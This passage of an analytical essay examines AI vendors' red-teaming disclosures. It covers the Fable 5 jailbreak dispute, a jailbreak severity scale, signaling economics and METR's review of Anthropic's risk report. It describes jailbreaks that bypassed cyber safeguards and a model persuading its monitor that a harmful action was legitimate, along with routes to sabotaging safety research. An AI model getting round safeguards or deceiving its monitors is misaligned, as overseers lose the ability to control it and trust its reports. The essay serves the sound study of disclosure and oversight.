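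Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and agreed. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused one request but then helped with ordinary defensive work, and the researchers had to do several steps by hand. She argues that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

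The government's side is harder to assess because most of it comes from unnamed officials, who maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote publicly that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source familiar with the government's thinking who complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, and reports that at least five other companies had called officials.

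Two reports would strengthen the government's case if true. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* states that the National Security Agency (NSA) examined Amazon's findings and concluded that someone could remove the guardrails. Semafor, as Nolan recounts, reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. But Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. On June 12 Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass.

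The strongest argument for the government is that the method Amazon's researchers used might have worked on harder flaws. They demonstrated it on flaws that weaker models could also find, and a demonstration shows only the least that a method can do. This argument doesn't depend on either report. Anthropic's posts compare Fable 5 with other models on Amazon's examples and don't report any trial of the method on harder targets. UK AISI had needed only about two days to extend a jailbreak from single answers to parts of an attack.

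Amazon's result was also a strange trigger, because UK AISI's result, which Anthropic had published on launch day, seems more worrying. It involved malicious actions and not just the repair of faulty code. Anthropic later wrote that the jailbreaks reported so far fell into its minor category. That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's description, unless Anthropic was leaving out tests it had arranged itself.

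The order is weak evidence about the safeguards. The NSA had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, after a dispute over which foreign organisations could use the earlier Mythos model, according to Herrera and Nolan, who cite The Washington Post. In July, the official in charge of export controls told a congressional committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026). An outsider who knew only that the government had stopped the product would probably have imagined a far worse break than the one Anthropic and Moussouris describe.

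### A new classifier

Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. The company had to accept more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, which partly confirms Moussouris's warning. In July, Moussouris was still criticising "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders.

As with the updated browser safeguards for Mythos 5, the 99% figure comes from testing a fix against the attack it was built to stop. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which Amazon had bypassed, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls.

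The department withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. In a letter described by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

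### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

During the dispute, the two sides had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version after Fable 5's return. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the points.

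| Factor | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many kinds of task |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or its finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

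If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. Anthropic illustrates the first rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, disclosed publicly in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it before anyone knew of it would have been severe, but the same output would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

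If Anthropic's account of Amazon's findings is accurate, the bypass would also be rated CJS-0. The government would presumably object that this rating reflects only the examples, not the method. The scale allows for that objection, since assessors are supposed to consider how many tasks a method works on and can raise the rating if the rules understate the danger. But someone has to test the method on harder tasks first, and a vendor whose product is at stake has a reason not to test beyond the examples.

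A published list of jailbreaks with their scores would resemble the attack-potential scores for smart cards, but would also cover what the attacker gains. Claims about severity need careful wording, though. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. If "critical" means the same as on the draft scale, the statement does not rule out that someone had found a jailbreak at CJS-3, the high-severity level.

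### What readers could expect on June 9

Someone who read only the launch post's sentence about red-teaming hours could reasonably expect that ordinary users wouldn't stumble on a way to unlock all of Fable 5's hacking abilities. They would have no reason to expect narrow bypasses to be rare, because the sentence wasn't about those.

The system card made such bypasses look almost certain. Participants in the public bounty had broken one task per 50,000 attempts, and Anthropic was about to offer the product to hundreds of millions of people. If 100,000 of those people each made one attempt and did as well as the bounty's participants, they would break about two tasks. The contracted testers' results supported the same conclusion, and Anthropic warned that it couldn't rule out jailbreaks.

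UK AISI's results justified a more specific worry, that a skilled team might turn a partial jailbreak into a universal one within days or weeks. On June 30, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The launch claim had therefore held for three weeks, but the public could attack the product for less than four days of that time. Expert testers continued to work on it, so the period still provides some evidence, though much weaker evidence than three weeks of public use would have provided.

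The automated comparison supported a narrower expectation, that Fable 5 would be harder to misuse than Opus 4.8. Nothing reported in June contradicts it.

Customers could not have predicted the suspension from any of the tests. A company that moved its software work to Fable 5 on launch day lost access for more than two weeks, even though no one had attacked the company. The suspension depended on how officials reacted to a narrow bypass, and by June 9 neither Anthropic nor the government had published a rule for responding to one.

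## Why vendors publish hours and what would tell outsiders more

Anthropic's sentence about 1,000 hours in the Fable 5 launch post was true, but it left out the bounty's two narrower breaks. Vendors benefit from looking secure, and they choose which facts to put first. Outsiders should therefore ask whether a vendor with a much less secure product could have published the same figure.

### Hours as a signal

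The economist Michael Spence studied a similar problem in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't see which applicants are productive, and every applicant will claim to be. Spence showed that education can help employers tell productive applicants from the rest even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as productive people find it easier to complete.

In his example, productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and the others are worth 1. A unit of education costs productive workers 0.5 and the others 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least $y$ units and 1 to everyone else. Studying then raises anyone's pay by 1, so only the productive workers will study if

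$$\frac{y}{2} < 1 < y$$

which holds for any $y$ between 1 and 2. If education cost both groups the same, no value of $y$ would separate them.

Paying for red-teaming hours doesn't show that a product is secure, because the hours cost the same for a weak product as for a strong one. People can attack either for equally long, so at $100 an hour, 5,000 hours cost $500,000 in both cases. If a reputation for security is worth more than that in sales, both vendors will pay for the hours, and if it is worth less, neither will.

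A claim that combines effort with outcome works better. Suppose a vendor wants to announce 3,000 hours in a row without a serious break, and restarts the count whenever testers find one. If breaks come at a steady rate $\lambda$ per hour, the average number of hours needed to get a clean run of $T$ hours is

$$\frac{e^{\lambda T}-1}{\lambda}$$

For a product that testers break once in 10,000 hours on average, this takes about 3,500 hours and costs about $350,000. For one that they break once in 500 hours, it takes about 201,000 hours and costs about $20 million. The vendor of the weaker product could spend less by fixing the flaws testers find, but that would also make the product better.

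So a count of red-teaming hours can be a signal in Spence's sense only if the vendor also reports the result, as in "3,000 hours without a serious break." But the vendor decides what counts as serious, and a narrow enough definition would make a clean run easy for any vendor to achieve.

### What silence about results implies

Spence's workers cannot directly prove that they are productive, but an AI vendor often has test results it could show. Two papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, argue that if a seller can prove its quality cheaply, buyers should take silence as bad news.

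Suppose five vendors know that attacks on their products succeed 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. If all of them stay silent, buyers will assume the average, 15.2%, for each. The three best vendors can improve on that by publishing their rates. Buyers will then assume 30%, the average of the remaining two, so the vendor at 20% publishes too. Only the vendor at 40% stays silent, and buyers can infer that it is the worst.

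This reasoning works only if buyers know that the vendor has a result. Suppose they think each vendor has a 50% chance of having run the test. A silent vendor might be a good one that never ran the test, so buyers will estimate about 19% for any vendor that publishes nothing. The vendors at 20% and 40% both do better by keeping quiet.

AI buyers often can't tell whether a vendor withheld a test result or never ran the test. In VentureBeat's comparison of system cards, the attack success rate after 100 attempts is 63.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding and "Not published" for all the OpenAI models. A reader can't tell which explanation applies to OpenAI. VentureBeat advises buyers to ask vendors for success rates at 50 and 200 attempts. Asking directly removes some of the ambiguity, because the vendor has to give the figure, admit that it has none or refuse to answer.

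An omission from one document can also mislead readers. OpenAI's public page on prompt injection mentions thousands of hours of red-teaming but no success rates, although the company had already published some rates in its system card for ChatGPT agent. A reader who assumed the worst from the page alone would have judged OpenAI too harshly.

### Reasons for withholding results

Vendors have three main reasons for keeping results private, and each has some force.

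Publishing attacks can help attackers, which is a good reason to withhold the text of a working jailbreak. But this hardly applies to the number of successful attacks, the dates testers found them or the hours each one took. A breakdown by setting might show attackers where to aim, so a vendor could reasonably delay it until the weaknesses are fixed. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that many weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix, so the delay may be long. Even so, Anthropic once published a full set of 38,961 red-team attacks on an early model to help others test their own models.

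Readers will compare success rates from unlike tests, and VentureBeat's table shows how easily this happens. Vendors can object to publishing the rates for that reason. Anthropic saw the problem early. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had called for standardised red teaming and published an overview of four approaches, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. But hours are even harder to compare than success rates, so a vendor that publishes hours can't consistently use this reason to withhold the rates. It could publish the test conditions along with the rates.

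Third, customers and officials may punish a vendor that reports honestly. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 contained a good deal of bad news. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* goes through sections on direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and on unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A rival that published no such problems could look safer to a careless reader.

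The suspension of Fable 5 is a doubtful example of such a penalty, because officials acted on Amazon's findings and not on the more worrying UK AISI result that Anthropic itself had published. Vendors still have an incentive to withhold unfavourable results. Large buyers can weaken it by asking every bidder for the same figures and treating a missing answer as no better than the worst one they receive. Regulators can require all vendors to provide the figures.

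### Diligence and security

The best argument for publishing hours is that they indicate how seriously a vendor takes the problem. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, described a plan to stay ahead of attackers by "investing heavily" in automated red teaming and rapid response (both quoted in Fortune, 2025). If that is right, customers are relying on the vendor's future fixes as well as the current product. A vendor that has paid for thousands of hours probably has people who can recognise an attack, a way of receiving reports and a budget for fixes, which makes it a safer choice than a vendor that does no red teaming.

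An insurer or a court might also want to know whether the vendor took reasonable care, apart from how much risk remains. Hours are relevant evidence of that, although a vendor could spend many hours on the wrong kind of testing.

But diligence doesn't guarantee a secure product. In July 2026, eight months after OpenAI published its "thousands of hours", The Hacker News (2026) quoted the company as saying that its previous models were "highly vulnerable" to GPT-Red, its new automated attacker. There is no reason to think the earlier hours were fake or the testers lazy. OpenAI had worked hard, and its models were still weak against a better attacker. OpenAI was also diligent in building that attacker and admitting the weakness it found.

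When OpenAI announced GPT-Red, it also reported a sixfold reduction in failures on its hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection. That outcome is more useful than an hour count, though a buyer would also need the starting failure rate.

Decisions that cost a company money can be stronger evidence of its commitment to safety than red-teaming hours. In October 2026 Dario Amodei answered a critic of Anthropic by listing things the company had done for safety at commercial cost, including strict biological safeguards and the delayed release of Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the cost was substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to act in several cases. These actions come closer to Spence's condition than hours do, because giving up revenue for safety is less attractive to a company that doesn't value safety and gets only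 the reputation in return. But they signal what a company cares about, and a company that cares a great deal about safety can still ship a product with a serious weakness.

A vendor can also test a safeguard thoroughly and then fail to run it properly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier. Customers could not have learned about the gap from the number of hours spent attacking the classifiers.

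For a buyer judging a vendor's diligence, the time the vendor takes to fix a reported flaw is probably more useful than the time testers spent attacking the system. OpenAI fixed the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent within one business day. According to VentureBeat, outside testers' success rate against GPT-5 fell from 89% to below 1% within two weeks of patching. The drop may overstate the improvement if the testers reused the same attacks, but it shows that OpenAI was responding.

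### The "security theater" critique

Some researchers think that public talk of red teaming reassures people more than it informs them. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six exercises, on models including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what organisers should report.

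Specific examples of harmful behaviour were public for only three of the six exercises. None of the organisers gave the full cost, although this would have been fairly safe to publish. Reports often left out details of fixes, so readers had trouble judging whether the developer had dealt with the problems. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model.

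Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", a term for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. But they also found that in every case they studied, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. No model was withheld, but this is weak evidence of theatre because developers may have fixed the worst problems before release.

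The critique is partly out of date. Feffer and colleagues could study only what companies had disclosed by early 2024, and today's system cards contain far more. For its coding tests, for example, Anthropic reports the attacker, the number of attempts, the safeguards and the result. But the critique still applies to an hour count published without results, which reassures readers while giving them almost nothing to check.

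Later work has mostly extended the critique. *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which shares three authors with the 2024 paper, argues that AI red teams should adopt the habits of older cybersecurity teams, such as writing rules of engagement and imitating realistic attackers. Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported the planning stage before an attack, and none of the cyber papers reported exploiting an AI component. Real attackers target the weakest part of the whole system, whether or not it is an AI component. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also argues that current efforts concentrate on flaws in models and that red teaming is only a small part of the tools a developer needs. On either view, 5,000 hours spent on a model could leave the software around it almost untested.

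*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness, that a company's own testers may be too alike and may look only for harms the company has defined. It proposes public red teaming, run with government bodies. In one American pilot, 457 people enrolled, and the organisers drew the testers for a later in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers. Public red teaming can find problems that specialists overlook, but it is less suited to measuring resistance to a skilled attacker. The pilot's tasks were also mild, such as getting a film-and-television assistant to reveal spoilers.

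### What METR saw in the private version

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, could compare what Anthropic publishes with what it keeps private. In its August risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models acting against human intentions) was low as of July 15, 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version of the report.

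A Japanese news article, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that METR agreed the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. One benchmark, for instance, was a poor substitute for testing whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring, because it missed tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. A model later used that tactic in a real incident.

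The private version also contained examples of worrying behaviour and how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that two routes a model might take to sabotage safety research were riskier. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items and have a red team attack the monitoring system from end to end.

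This case concerns a company's own models rather than outside attackers, but the monitoring is a safeguard like any other. The public and private reports gave the same overall conclusion. A handful of cases showing how the safeguard had performed changed the reviewers' view of it, and an hour count leaves out that kind of evidence.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) agreed with another of Anthropic's low-risk conclusions but found the evidence in the report inadequate to support it. METR relied partly on evidence that appeared later, including its own tests. Similarly, a product with many red-teaming hours may well be secure, even though the hours don't show that it is.

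A true statement can also hide how close a result is to a threshold. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 and said a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

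Outside reviewers can report such gaps only if their contracts let them. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose this and to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore knew how much was missing, which an hour count usually doesn't show.

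On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff access close to that of its own risk team. Jurkovic and colleagues had taken on their review earlier, under older terms. The new arrangement lets METR publish without approval, though Anthropic still decides which passages fall into the categories it may remove. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Those are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to discount its criticisms, since friendly reviewers would be more likely to err in Anthropic's favour.

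### What the rules require

Regulation could remove the disadvantage of reporting honestly by making every vendor report, but current rules mostly send the details to officials. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. Their technical documentation must describe how they arranged any internal or external red teaming. The EU's AI Office can request this documentation, but buyers have no right to do so.

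The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to give the AI Office a report on each covered model, including evaluation results. They have to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The chapter focuses on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a firm worried about its email agent may learn little from the summary.

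A 2023 US executive order required developers of the largest models to report their red-teaming results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It doesn't require them to publish a success rate, a number of attempts or a record of finds. Companies that sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge, promise to work with independent auditors and evaluators, but there is no common standard yet for what evaluators see or how they report it.

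A vendor can comply with all of these and still tell an ordinary customer only that it spent thousands of hours on red-teaming. For now, better disclosure depends mainly on what buyers demand.

### A fuller disclosure

Feffer and colleagues end their 2024 paper with questions for organisers of red teaming about the version under test, its existing safeguards, the testers' access and resources, the criteria for success, and how the developer will check its fixes. The answers, together with a record of the flaws found over time, would give outsiders most of what they need to judge the remaining risk.

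Suppose a vendor writes, "We have spent thousands of hours red teaming our email agent against prompt injection." The table shows what the vendor could publish instead. The vendor, product and all numbers are invented.

| Item | Disclosure (invented) |
|---|---|
| Version | Email agent 4.2, with the safeguards customers get. The first 2,400 hours went on earlier builds and the last 600 on a build that differs from 4.2 only in one repair |
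| Goal | Make the agent leak, delete or send mail against its user's wishes |
| Access | Programming interface with unlimited attempts; testers knew the design but couldn't see classifier scores |
| Testers | 24 people, averaging 125 hours: 18 contractors on hourly pay and six from an outside firm, with a bonus for each break |
| Serious breaks in each block of 600 hours | 9, 5, 3, 2, 1 |
| Independent finds | Two or more testers found 14 of the 20 breaks; one tester found each of the other six |
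| Retests | All 20 original attacks now fail. Six new testers spent 120 hours on variants and got past three repairs; two of those are fixed and one is still open |
| Success of fixed attacks on 4.2 | 10 of 5,000 attempts (0.2%) |
| Success of adaptive attacks on 4.2 | 36 of 2,000 attempts (1.8%), with 50 attempts at each of 40 scenarios |
| Scenarios broken | 6 of 20 where the agent can send mail; 0 of 20 where it can only read |
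| Not tested | Calendar invitations and attachments |
| Publication | The outside firm may publish its own account without the vendor's approval |

A competent vendor would have nearly all of this in its records already.

A buyer who saw only the total might assume 3,000 hours without a serious break. Littlewood and Strigini's formula would then give a 3% chance of a break in the next 100 hours of similar work. With the details, the buyer can count only the last 600 hours, which included one break, and the chance rises to 27%. The falling number of finds suggests that testers were running out of easy attacks, but six breaks were each found by only one person, which suggests that more remain.

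The success rates help the buyer estimate its risk from different kinds of attacker. If it receives 1,000 mass-produced injections a year, about two should work. An attacker who targets the buyer and adapts to its defences is much more likely to succeed, at least if the agent can send mail. The buyer could turn off sending, but zero breaks in 20 scenarios is consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%. It might therefore ask for a larger test before connecting the agent to anything confidential. It should also keep the agent away from attachments until somebody has tested attacks that use them.

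A launch post has no room for the whole table, but the vendor could write, "In the last 600 of 3,000 hours, testers found one serious break, which we have fixed. Given 50 attempts each, adaptive attacks still broke 6 of 20 test set-ups that could send mail, and none of 20 that could only read it."
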